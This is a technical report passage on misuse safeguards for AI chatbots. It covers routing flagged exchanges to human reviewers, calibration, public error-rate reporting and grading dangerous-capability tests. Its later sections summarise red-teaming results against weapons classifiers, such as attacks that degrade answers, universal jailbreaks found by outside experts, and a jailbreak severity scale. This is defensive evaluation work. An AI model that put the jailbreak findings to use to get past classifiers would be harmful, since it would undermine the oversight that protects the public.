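Some of this information could help attackers, especially detailed results for particular techniques. The developer can give those results to an independent evaluator and publish overall figures. An attacker learns little about how to defeat a classifier from its overall recall and false-positive rate, but without those figures nobody outside the company can tell whether 85% fewer blocks means a better safeguard or just a looser one.

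## Sending cases to human reviewers

A system that blocks automatically has to treat every exchange as either a violation or not. With selective prediction, the classifier decides only the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. Suppose the example service, which flags about 5,090 exchanges a day, has enough reviewers to read 500. The operator has to choose which 500 they read and what the system does with the other 4,590.

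### When a review is worth its cost

Chow published the basic rule in 1970, and Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, restate it. Let any error cost 1 and a review cost c, and suppose reviewers are always right. If an exchange has probability p of being a violation, allowing it costs p on average and blocking it costs 1 − p. The system would choose the cheaper of the two, so a review is worthwhile when

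c < min(p, 1 − p)

A case should go to a reviewer when its probability p lies between c and 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, reviewers should see every case with p between 0.2 and 0.8. If it costs more than half as much, they should see none, because choosing the more likely label is wrong at most half the time.

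When the two errors have different costs, the same comparison gives

review cost / C_miss < p < 1 − review cost / C_false

Suppose a miss is assigned a loss of 1,000, a false block a loss of 1 and a review a loss of 0.5. Reviewers should then read every exchange with a probability between 0.0005 and 0.5. The service's 5,090 flagged exchanges have an average probability of 1.8%, so most of them probably qualify. If the loss from a review were larger than the loss from a false block, the range would be empty, and blocking doubtful exchanges would result in a smaller loss than reading them.

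Chow's rule only requires probabilities to be on the correct side of two cut-offs. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that when c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. They therefore train a separate classifier for each cut-off and never estimate p. An operator whose costs don't vary between cases can also find the two cut-offs by trying different scores on labelled data.

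### Guaranteeing an error rate

Costs are often hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of deciding what it costs for a self-driving car to hand control back to the driver. An operator can instead set a target for one quantity and optimise another. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to do this. The operator can cap the error rate among automatic decisions and automate as many cases as possible, or fix the share of automatic decisions and make as few errors as possible. A team that can review 500 cases a day faces the second problem, and needs only a ranking of cases by their chance of error to solve it.

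El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the strictest cap, which allows no errors. Their method gives a verdict only when all the candidate rules that fit every training example agree, and otherwise abstains. If the correct rule is among the candidates, the verdict can't be wrong. With a finite list of candidates, the share of cases on which the method abstains shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With an infinite list, it must abstain on every case for some distributions. Content policies don't meet the assumption that one candidate is correct, because trained reviewers disagree about some cases and no rule can match all their labels.

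#### A cap that holds with high probability

Geifman and El-Yaniv allow some errors and don't assume that a perfect rule exists. Their method takes a trained classifier and a labelled sample that played no part in training it. It sorts the sample by the classifier's confidence, tries a cut-off, and counts the errors among the m cases above it. It then finds the largest true error rate b that is reasonably compatible with that count, by solving

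Σ (from j = 0 to errors) C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ / k

Here δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and k is the number of cut-offs the method will try. The method tries a lower cut-off, which automates more cases, if b is below the target, and a higher one if b is above it. Each try halves the remaining range, so a sample of 5,000 needs 13 tries. With that sample, a 1% target and a δ of 5%, at least 554 cases must lie above the cut-off, even if the classifier gets all of them right.

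On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network was 93.5% accurate when it classified every image. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of 1% and allowed a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. The network classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it classified 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

The method needs only a ranking by confidence. A poor ranking doesn't invalidate the bound, but it may leave no useful cut-off that reaches the target. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that such guarantees cover a single target the operator fixes in advance. An operator who tries several targets and keeps the most attractive result needs a stricter test.

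When misuse is rare, a cap on the overall error rate is too easy to meet, because a system that allowed everything would meet it. Capping the share of automatic blocks that are mistaken makes more sense. At the example service, only 50 of the 500 highest-scoring flags are violations. If no smaller group at the top consists almost entirely of violations, no cut-off would keep mistaken blocks below 5% of automatic blocks. In that case, the service would have to send its flags to reviewers or accept a looser cap.

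Messoudi and Mansar use the same kind of test for systems that have no reviewers. Uncertain cases get a cautious default, such as blocking. If no threshold passes the test, every case gets the default. For a chatbot, this would mean refusing all requests, so an operator without reviewers should check before launch whether any threshold passes.

#### A cap that holds on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simpler method for losses that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. The miss rate is one example, since lowering the threshold for review can't cause the system to miss more violations. Given n labelled violations, the operator chooses the highest threshold for which

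(number missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target miss rate. The 1 added to the number missed treats the next violation as a miss, which is the worst case. With 200 labelled violations and a 10% target, the threshold may miss 19 of them. With fewer than nine, no threshold can meet the target unless it flags everything.

The scores don't have to be calibrated, but the violations in the sample have to be exchangeable with future ones, meaning that all of them, past and future, are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Violations that reviewers found by reviewing flagged cases don't meet this requirement, and a guarantee based on them covers only the kinds of misuse that the old classifier could already detect.

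The cap also applies to the average over many possible samples, so the miss rate at a particular threshold may exceed it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on finding polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on missed pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

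This method can't directly cap the error rate among automatic decisions, because that rate can rise as the system becomes more cautious. If two of 100 automatic verdicts are wrong and the operator sends 20 correct ones to reviewers, the error rate among the remaining 80 rises from 2% to 2.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail by almost any amount for losses that can rise in this way. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to methods whose chosen threshold is stable, meaning roughly that one additional example hardly changes the result.

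### Allowing for reviewers' mistakes

Chow's rule assumes that reviewers are always right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, drop this assumption. If reviews cost nothing extra and all errors are equally bad, the system should pass a case to a reviewer when

P(reviewer is right | case) ≥ P(classifier is right | case)

Suppose the classifier has a 75% chance of being right about a technical chemistry question, and general reviewers are right about 70% of such questions. The system should use the classifier's answer, even though that answer is uncertain. If a chemist would be right 95% of the time, the system should send the case to the chemist.

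Confidence scores for the classifier and the reviewer are enough to apply this rule, but Mozannar and Sontag show why it can be better to train the classifier with the reviewers in mind. In their example, a simple classifier can't do well on both of two groups of cases, and the expert is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone compromises between the groups and does badly on both. If the developer instead trains it together with the rule for passing on cases, the classifier can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one.

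This training requires both reviewers' verdicts and correct labels. Many moderation teams treat the reviewer's verdict as the correct label, so their data cannot show reviewers' errors. The operator therefore needs a panel of specialists to judge a sample of cases again.

The table compares what these methods require. All of them can fail if live traffic changes.

| Method | What the score must provide | What it promises | What must hold in future |
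|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Probabilities on the correct side of two cut-offs | Lowest expected cost | The probabilities and costs still apply |
| El-Yaniv and Wiener | No score, but a list of rules that includes a perfect one | No errors among automatic decisions | The perfect rule still applies |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | A ranking by confidence | An error rate below the target, with a stated probability | New cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the sample |
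| Conformal risk control | A ranking | An average loss below the target | New cases are exchangeable with the sample |
| Learning to defer | The chance that the classifier and the reviewer are each right | Fewest expected errors by the two together | Cases and reviewers resemble those in the training data |

### Spending 500 reviews on 5,090 flags

Suppose a tenth of the service's flags concern severe harms, such as help with weapons, where each violation causes 1,000 units of harm. The rest concern ordinary harms, where each violation causes 5 units. As before, the 500 highest-scoring flags contain 50 violations and the other 4,590 contain 40.

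| Group | Flags | Violations | Chance of a violation | Expected harm per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, high-scoring | 50 | 5 | 10% | 100 |
| Severe, lower-scoring | 450 | 4 | 0.9% | 8.9 |
| Ordinary, high-scoring | 450 | 45 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Ordinary, lower-scoring | 4,140 | 36 | 0.9% | 0.04 |

If the service allows every flagged exchange that nobody reads, the choice of cases has these average results:

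| How the team chooses 500 cases | Violations found | Harm from those violations |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all flags | 9 | 920 |
| The 500 highest scores | 50 | 5,225 |
| 400 from the highest 500, 100 from the rest | 41 | 4,270 |
| Highest probability times severity | 9 | 9,000 |

Reviewing cases in order of probability times severity finds no more violations than choosing at random, but the violations it finds account for almost all of the harm. Judging the team by the number of violations it found would therefore make the ordering look useless when it isn't. The severity figures can be rough, because the lower-scoring severe flags rank ahead of the high-scoring ordinary ones as long as severe harms are more than about 11 times as bad as ordinary ones.

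Sampling within bands finds about nine fewer violations a day than reading the top 500, but it lets the team estimate the violation rate among the flags it leaves unread. After 30 days, the team will have labelled 3,000 lower-scoring flags and found about 26 violations, which is enough to estimate that the rate among such flags is between roughly 0.6% and 1.3%. A team that reads only the top 500 would not find out if the lower band became more dangerous. Ordering by probability times severity has a similar problem, because in this example nobody reads any ordinary flags.

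The best order also depends on what happens to unread cases. If the service blocks them, reviewers can't prevent any more violations, but they can release harmless exchanges. They should therefore start with the flags least likely to be violations, at least among those where a mistake would do equal harm. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* suggests reviewing a mixture of the most toxic and the most uncertain comments on platforms that can remove content only with a moderator's approval.

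### Predicting when a moderation model is wrong

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict is correct. The language model answers "yes", "no", "inconclusive" for lack of evidence, or "inconclusive" because the policy is unclear. The second model is a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small, and its inputs are several measures based on the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the answer was inconclusive. If the predicted chance of a correct verdict is too low, the case goes to a reviewer.

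Bachar and colleagues tested nine language models on short videos in 12 languages and seven of them on OpenAI's moderation texts. They compared the second model with three simple measures of uncertainty, such as the gap between the two most likely answers. The table shows results for four of the language models. The AUC, given here out of 100, measures how well each method ranks correct verdicts above wrong ones. The costs are those Bachar and colleagues report.

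| Language model and data | AUC, best simple measure | AUC, second model | Lowest cost, simple measures | Cost, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, texts | 83.6 | 93.5 | $132 | $38 |
| GPT-4o, texts | 90.5 | 90.6 | $74 | $51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, texts | 82.2 | 87.6 | $122 | $77 |
| Qwen3-14B, texts | 90.0 | 92.1 | $98 | $56 |
| GPT-4o mini, videos | 84.0 | 88.7 | $37 | $22 |
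| GPT-4o, videos | 85.0 | 84.4 | $40 | $29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, videos | 75.2 | 68.3 | $51 | $40 |
| Qwen3-14B, videos | 74.3 | 73.8 | $36 | $36 |

The second model ranked verdicts better for all seven language models on texts, but for only three of nine models on videos. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it lowered the cost on videos mainly by sending 20 of them to reviewers instead of 90. The published costs imply that it caught about 8 of the 45 errors, while the simple measure with the lowest cost caught about 24.

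The reported savings are larger than ordinary accounting would show. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, estimating the first from reviewers' pay and the second from lost business. Their formula adds a cost for each missed error and also subtracts a credit for each error a reviewer catches, so catching an error counts twice. For GPT-4o mini on texts, the published figures imply that the second model caught about 100 of 150 errors with 148 reviews, while the best simple measure needed 331 reviews to catch about 103. That is a real improvement, but if we count only the cost of reviews and missed errors, the total falls from about $219 to $123, or 44%, rather than the reported 71%. Trusting every verdict without review would cost $127, so the reviews saved only about $4 in this test.

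The formula also affects the threshold for review. With ordinary costs, a case should go to a reviewer only if its verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The double-counting lowers this to 32%, so reviewers receive many cases that aren't worth reviewing. If errors cost an operator far more than reviews, the operator would want a lower threshold anyway. The costs don't carry over to live traffic, because the test sets contained a fixed number of errors after Bachar and colleagues had removed many of the cases that the language models got right.

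Bachar and colleagues also asked the language models to write out their reasoning before answering, but left this out of their main results. They report, without giving figures, that the written reasoning inflated the models' confidence and harmed calibration, which agrees with what Chegini and colleagues found for safety classifiers.

The two kinds of "inconclusive" answer can help route cases as well as predict errors. Cases that lack evidence can go to senior reviewers, while cases that the policy doesn't cover can go to the people who write it. A better ranking of cases won't help much if 50 reviewers each have to guess what an unclear rule means.

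### How platforms order their queues

Facebook's practice resembles Chow's rule. The company says its systems may remove content they rate as nearly certain to break the rules, and that they rank less certain content for reviewers. The 2020 paper *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* notes that uncalibrated scores are enough to remove the most obvious violations.

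Meta orders its review queue by severity, virality and likelihood. It says reviewers used to spend most of their time on content that users had reported, much of it harmless or minor, and that many of their decisions did little to improve its automated systems. Meta defines severity as how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline, which mixes the probability of harm with its size.

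Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) proposed calculating the total impact of harmful content by multiplying the number of views by the impact of each view. The company said it couldn't compare the impact of different harms numerically, but could categorise and prioritise them. This amounts to an ordinal scale of severity. If all cases go into a single queue, however, someone still has to decide how many views of a hateful post outweigh one view of terrorist propaganda.

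A post also keeps gaining views while it waits for review. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the harm from delay as proportional to a post's views, which may surge or stop unpredictably, and derives a priority score for choosing the next post to review. Virality matters less for a chatbot conversation, which usually has only one reader. The nearest equivalent is how soon the user could act on the answer, or whether the user is still asking for more.

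*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), an earlier version of *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, criticises the usual practice of sending reviewers every post that scores between two fixed cut-offs. The numbers of posts and available reviewers vary, so fixed cut-offs create a backlog at some times and leave reviewers with too little to do at others. Expected harm can also be a poor guide to which posts need human review. Suppose one kind of post is almost always mildly harmful, while another is usually harmless but occasionally terrible. The first kind's expected harm may be closer to the borderline, but reviewing the second is more likely to change the decision.

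Their method sends a post to reviewers if the harm that a review could prevent over the post's lifetime outweighs the delay it would cause. It estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so the standard for review rises as the queue grows. Lykouris and Weng prove that, when posts stay visible for a long time, this method outperforms relying only on the classifier or only on people. But they assume that reviewers always discover the true harm, so an operator would have to combine their method with an estimate of reviewers' errors.

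### Reviewing content that nobody flagged

Reviewers who read only flagged content can't discover what the classifier misses. Facebook (2019) argued that failing to detect or report violations can expose people to more of them than slow removal does. The company therefore measures prevalence, which counts both detected and undetected violations.

Unflagged content also matters for training. Lykouris and Weng describe a problem they call selective sampling, in which the classifier's scores determine which posts people label, and the classifier then learns from those labels. If it gives a new kind of attack a low score, nobody labels an example, and the score stays low. To address this, they reserve some reviews for the posts whose labels would teach the classifier the most, and move those posts to the front of the queue. They keep at most one such post waiting at a time to limit how much of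 the reviewers' time this takes.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used a small human review to check for violations its classifiers had missed. It flagged a Reddit comment if at least 80 of 97 classifiers labeled it a violation. The first author read a random sample of 1,000 comments from 2016 and 2017 and found that the classifiers missed few violations. The study covered comments from 2020, so the authors read another 400 unflagged comments from that year and found the same. Even if none of those 400 were violations, up to about 0.7% of unflagged comments could have been, which is good enough for common rudeness.

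Random checks of this size would almost never find a missed violation at the example service, but they could still reveal a common problem, such as an entire category of violations that the classifier misses. To look for rare misses, the team can read exchanges just below the threshold and exchanges that a second, very different detector has flagged.

### How a displayed score can sway a reviewer

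*CST* (2026), a study of moderation in web discussions, points out that a risk score helps moderators choose which discussions to open, but doesn't show which messages matter or how to confirm a suspicion. The reply "I agree" might endorse an insult or support someone who objects to it, and a moderator has to read the earlier messages to tell which. A moderator who sees a high score beside that reply may be tempted to judge it without reading them.

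An uncalibrated score is especially misleading when a reviewer treats it as a probability. Suppose 1.8% of flagged exchanges are violations, and a reviewer finds evidence in one of them that is ten times as likely in a violation as in a benign exchange. This evidence should raise the probability of a violation to about 15%, but a reviewer who started from a displayed score of 0.97 would arrive at 99.7%. Even a calibrated score can mislead a reviewer who starts from it and then treats a suspicious phrase in the exchange as new evidence, because the score already reflects that phrase and the reviewer counts it twice.

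Such errors also damage the data used for future calibration. If high scores led reviewers to confirm 5% of the service's 5,000 false flags, the reviewers would record 250 extra violations a day. Measured precision would rise from 1.8% to 6.7% without any improvement in the classifier.

Lykouris and Weng note that researchers who study people working with algorithms often worry about how closely those people follow the algorithm's advice. An operator can measure this on its own team by hiding the score for a random half of cases. If reviewers find violations in 10% of the top band without seeing the score and 15% when they see it, a test with 1,000 cases in each half would probably detect the difference. The simplest precaution is to show the score only after the reviewer has recorded a verdict. The operator should also shuffle each batch, because reviewers who know that the queue is sorted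 from most to least suspicious can infer a rough score from a case's position.

### Publishing error rates in the EU

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, except small companies, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms and search engines to break these indicators down by official EU language. These rules apply to an AI chatbot only if it counts as an intermediary service.

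The Act doesn't define the rate of error, and reasonable definitions can give very different results. Suppose the example service blocked all 5,090 flagged exchanges, 100 users appealed, and reviewers reversed 60 of the blocks.

| Definition | Reported error rate |
|---|---|
| Share of blocks that were wrong | 98% |
| Share of blocks that reviewers reversed on appeal | 1.2% |
| Share of benign exchanges that the system blocked | 0.05% |
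| Share of violations that the system missed | 10% |

Appeals are the easiest data to collect, but many people don't bother to appeal, so appeals provide little information about the other 4,990 blocks. To get a more accurate figure, a company can have reviewers judge a random sample of automatic decisions without telling them what the system decided. It should report wrong blocks and misses separately and state the denominator of each rate.

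### Referring a user to the police

Telling the police about a user is among the most serious actions an AI company can take after its systems flag a conversation, and OpenAI leaves that decision to people. In August 2025, the company said it sends conversations to a small team of reviewers if its systems detect that a user may be planning to harm others. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. It said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to them.

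On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, 2026, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI said afterwards that it had identified and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. It had considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In September, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reported that the province had sued the company for failing to notify the authorities. The suit alleges that OpenAI's safety systems flagged the account months before the attack (Moon, 2026; The Yeshiva World, *OPENAI SUED*).

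By OpenAI's account, the automated part of the system worked, because it brought the conversations to people's attention. The decision then depended on the words "credible", which concerns how likely an attack is, and "imminent", which concerns how soon it might happen. A user who will probably attack someone in eight months could count as a credible threat but not an imminent one. Two careful reviewers could also attach very different probabilities to "credible" without discovering that they disagreed.

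Under the cost-based rule, if missing a planned killing is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of carrying one out. Few people would call a 0.1% threat credible. At that threshold, police might visit hundreds of people who had written fiction or vented anger for each dangerous one, and such visits can do serious harm. Someone who thinks a needless referral is much worse than this ratio implies, or that police could do little with such weak evidence, would set the threshold higher.

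The right threshold depends partly on how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone, so one terrible outcome isn't enough to set it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown. Outsiders can't tell whether that is too many or too few without knowing how many cases reviewers considered and something about what the police found.

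Reviewers could make the standard easier to examine by recording their reasons and separate estimates of how likely an attack is, how serious it would be and how soon it might happen. Confirmed attacks will be too few to calibrate these estimates, but the estimates would still show whether reviewers apply the same standard. A manager could also send cases where an attack is unlikely but could be very severe to a threat assessment specialist before closing them.

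## Grading dangerous capabilities and severity

Before releasing a model, a developer tests how much dangerous help the model can give and how well its safeguards hold up under attack. A grader scores the responses, and the developer uses the scores to judge the model or safeguard as a whole. A test may produce only a few hundred responses, so experts can read many of them. But a grader that is consistently too lenient or too harsh can mislead the developer about a model that millions of people will use.

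A test also has no natural prevalence, because the share of successful attacks depends on which questions the developer chose and how hard the attackers tried. On a live service, the share of violating exchanges depends on what users do. If 12% of responses in a test are harmful, that figure applies to the test, and there is no live rate to convert it to.

### How a rubric grader works

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as particular facts or steps, that a grader looks for in a response. Anthropic used rubrics to score attacks on its weapons classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a procedure in which a language model writes a rubric for each of eight target questions. The grader calls a language model several times to assess a response against the rubric. A response counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as the response of a model without safeguards.

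If the unguarded model's answer to a question meets 16 of 20 criteria, a response obtained by an attacker counts as harmful when it meets at least 8. A grader that only checked whether the model refused would underrate the safeguard, because attacks that get past a classifier often make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

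The half-of-baseline rule measures how much of the unguarded model's help gets through, not how dangerous that help is. If a newer model's unguarded answer meets all 20 criteria, the threshold for counting a response as harmful rises to 10. A response that meets 9 is then no longer counted, although it would have been with the older model. If a weak model's unguarded answer meets only 4 criteria, a response that meets 2 counts as harmful. A developer that compares models over time should therefore also report results for a fixed threshold.

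The rule also gives every criterion the same weight. Meeting eight criteria that cover only background information would be enough to pass, while meeting seven that include the hardest step of the process would not. The developer can weight the criteria or make some compulsory, but it needs experts to decide which ones matter most.

Random errors matter most for responses near the pass mark. Suppose the grader judges each criterion correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. A response that actually meets 7 of the 20 criteria loses 0.7 points on average for criteria it meets and gains 1.3 for criteria it doesn't. Its expected score is 7.6, and it has about a 51% chance of reaching the pass mark of 8 and counting as harmful. Averaging several grades reduces errors that vary between attempts, but doesn't correct a misreading that the model repeats every time.

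A rubric can be wrong. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a study of safety grading with a separate rubric for each prompt, had experts check whether each rubric covered the harmful behaviour, drew a clear boundary and avoided contradictions. A rubric that failed any of these checks counted as unqualified. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to describe their human graders' qualifications and recruitment. In its example text, two microbiologists write the rubric, two others check it independently, and the developer discards five questions on which they disagree. As with disputed labels on live traffic, discarding these questions limits the result to cases that experts find clear.

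### How well model graders agree with experts

Graders agree more easily on a simple verdict than on a detailed score. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, three experts labelled responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the rubric, the model grader's verdicts or each other's labels. All three agreed on 97.88% of the labels. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and Tang, 2026) tested a language model as a grader of students' short science answers. The model agreed well with experts on binary choices, but agreed less as the rubric became more detailed.

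In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. They used a language model to judge how well each model resisted an attacker over several turns and how usable its harmful answers were. Three experts scored a sample of the same material.

| Comparison | Resistance to attack | Usability of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the experts (1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
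| Rank correlation between the judge and the experts | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Points by which the judge scored higher, out of 100 | 23.8 | 18.4 |

Of the two errors in the last row, overrating resistance makes a model look safer, and overrating the usability of its answers makes it look more dangerous. The judge is therefore neither cautious nor lenient overall, so subtracting a constant from all its scores wouldn't correct it. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models.

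The judge's rankings also call for caution. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.63 means that the judge and the experts would order two randomly chosen answers the same way about 72% of the time. Averaging over many answers makes comparisons between models more reliable, but only if the judge overrates every model by about the same amount. Over 41 months of model releases, the severity of harmful answers stayed within an 8.6-point band, less than half of the judge's 18.4-point excess. If the judge overrated models that write longer answers by a few extra points, for example, the models' order could change.

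### What a probability means for a grader

A grader's probability, like a misuse classifier's, must refer to an event that can be checked. The event could be "a panel of three qualified experts would judge this response sufficient to carry out the step it describes." If the grader is calibrated, such a panel would pass 70% of the responses the grader scores at 0.7.

A grader that matches experts on 95% of responses can still be poorly calibrated, for example if it reports complete certainty on every response. To check calibration, the developer has to compare the grader's stated confidence with experts' verdicts on responses like those in the test, and repeat the comparison for new kinds of questions, models or attacks.

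#### Correcting a success rate for the grader's errors

If the grader returns only a pass or a fail, the developer can still correct the overall success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier formula for estimating prevalence from a flag rate, sensitivity is the grader's recall on successful responses, and specificity is one minus its false-positive rate. The formula doesn't suit very rare misuse, but it can work in a test where successes are much more common.

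Suppose the grader marks 48 of 400 responses, or 12%, as successful. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, the corrected rate is

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 ≈ 8.2%

So about 33 of the responses really succeeded. The grader passed about 30 of these, along with 18 of the 367 that failed. We can't tell from the correction which 18 passes were wrong.

With these error rates, the uncorrected figure is too high when the true success rate is below a third and too low when it is above. These errors make strong safeguards look weaker than they are and weak ones look stronger, which understates the difference between them.

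The corrected rate is less certain than it looks because the developer also has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If experts measured these on 50 successful and 100 unsuccessful responses, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14% for the true success rate. Labelling 300 more unsuccessful responses would narrow the interval to between 4% and 13%. Labelling 300 more successful ones would hardly change it, because most responses in the test are failures and the grader's mistakes on those contribute far more to the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of, for example, ten responses of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

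The correction is still valid if the share of successes differs between the test and the experts' sample, but the grader's error rates must be the same in both. Those rates may differ between models. Suppose the grader also marks 12% of a second model's responses as successful, but this model writes long, convincing answers that don't work, and the grader's specificity on them is only 0.90. The second model's corrected rate is then 2.5%, less than a third of the first model's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that applying one set of error rates to several models requires justification, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the wrong one appear better.

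### From grades to a finding about a model

To turn grades into a finding such as "this model can give a novice substantial help," the developer has to choose a pass mark for each response and decide how many passes are enough. The pass mark can determine which of two models looks more dangerous. The table gives a hypothetical example with 200 responses from each model.

| Criteria a response must meet | Passes for model A | Passes for model B |
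|---|---|---|
| At least half | 24 | 16 |
| At least three-quarters | 4 | 12 |
| All | 0 | 5 |

Model A gives partial help more often, while model B helps less often but more completely. If an attacker needs complete instructions, B is more dangerous, but a developer that reported only the first row would conclude that A is. Jin and colleagues found that when models that resisted attacks well did comply, the content they produced was no less usable than other models' content. They therefore report both how often a model withholds harmful content and how severe the content is when it doesn't.

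Anthropic's tests also show why several pass marks are useful. Its system with separate input and output classifiers had about twice as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt as the one with a single classifier for the whole exchange. An attack counts as high-risk if it draws harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions. A stricter test requires answers to all eight, with at least half the detail the unguarded model gives. Four of the first system's 13 high-risk attacks met that standard, as did one of the second's two. By this measure, the first system had only about 1.3 times as many vulnerabilities per attempt. Neither ratio is precise with so few attacks, but reporting both shows how much the apparent improvement depends on the pass mark.

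For the two later systems, Cunningham and colleagues write that no attack in the paid red-teaming answered all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. This may be a stricter standard than requiring half the detail, in which case the two zeros can't be compared with the four and the one. The result also depends on who attacks. Experts working outside the payment scheme found universal jailbreaks for one of these systems, the cascade of two language models, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

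A strict pass mark also increases the effect of the grader's misses. If the grader recognises each harmful answer 90% of the time and its errors are independent, an attack that answers all eight questions has only a 43% chance of receiving eight passes, but a 96% chance of receiving more than five. Few attacks come near the pass mark, so experts can read all the answers from those that do.

What level of performance counts as dangerous remains a matter of judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from an industry body for AI developers, calls it inherently difficult to set clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk. An advanced capability may later become routine for defenders, and finding a vulnerability is useful to both attackers and defenders. A developer can make its judgement easier to check by choosing the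 pass marks before the test and publishing how many responses fall at each level.

#### Why a calibrated grader doesn't predict harm

Jin and colleagues define a dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an attacker along the path to misuse. They note that actual harm also depends on the user's intentions, where the model is deployed and any output filters. A calibrated score of 0.9 means experts would probably find a response sufficient for the step in question. For the response to cause harm, someone also has to want to cause it, get past the safeguards, follow the instructions correctly, obtain what they need and avoid being caught.

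These later steps are much more uncertain than the grade. If a person with a sufficient answer has between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing them, it makes little difference whether the grader's probability is 0.8 or 0.9. Some attackers would have succeeded without the model, so the model's contribution is only the increase in an attacker's chance of success.

### Grading the severity of jailbreaks

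When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer needs to decide how urgently to respond, even if nobody can estimate the probability of harm. Anthropic has published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for this purpose. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
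- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

If the capability gain is zero, assessors assign level 0 without determining the other three scores. Otherwise, they add the four scores to get an initial level.

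#### Adding the four scores

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Adding scores can produce such a scale, just as adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying numbers, but only if each extra point on any axis multiplies the risk by about the same factor. The scores are ordinal, so there is no reason to assume this.

Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, and that an extra point multiplies the risk by 10 for capability gain but by only 2 for the others. Two very different jailbreaks can then have the same total:

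| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability | Total | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help, hard to obtain | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 40,000 |
| Minor help, easier to obtain and use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 320 |

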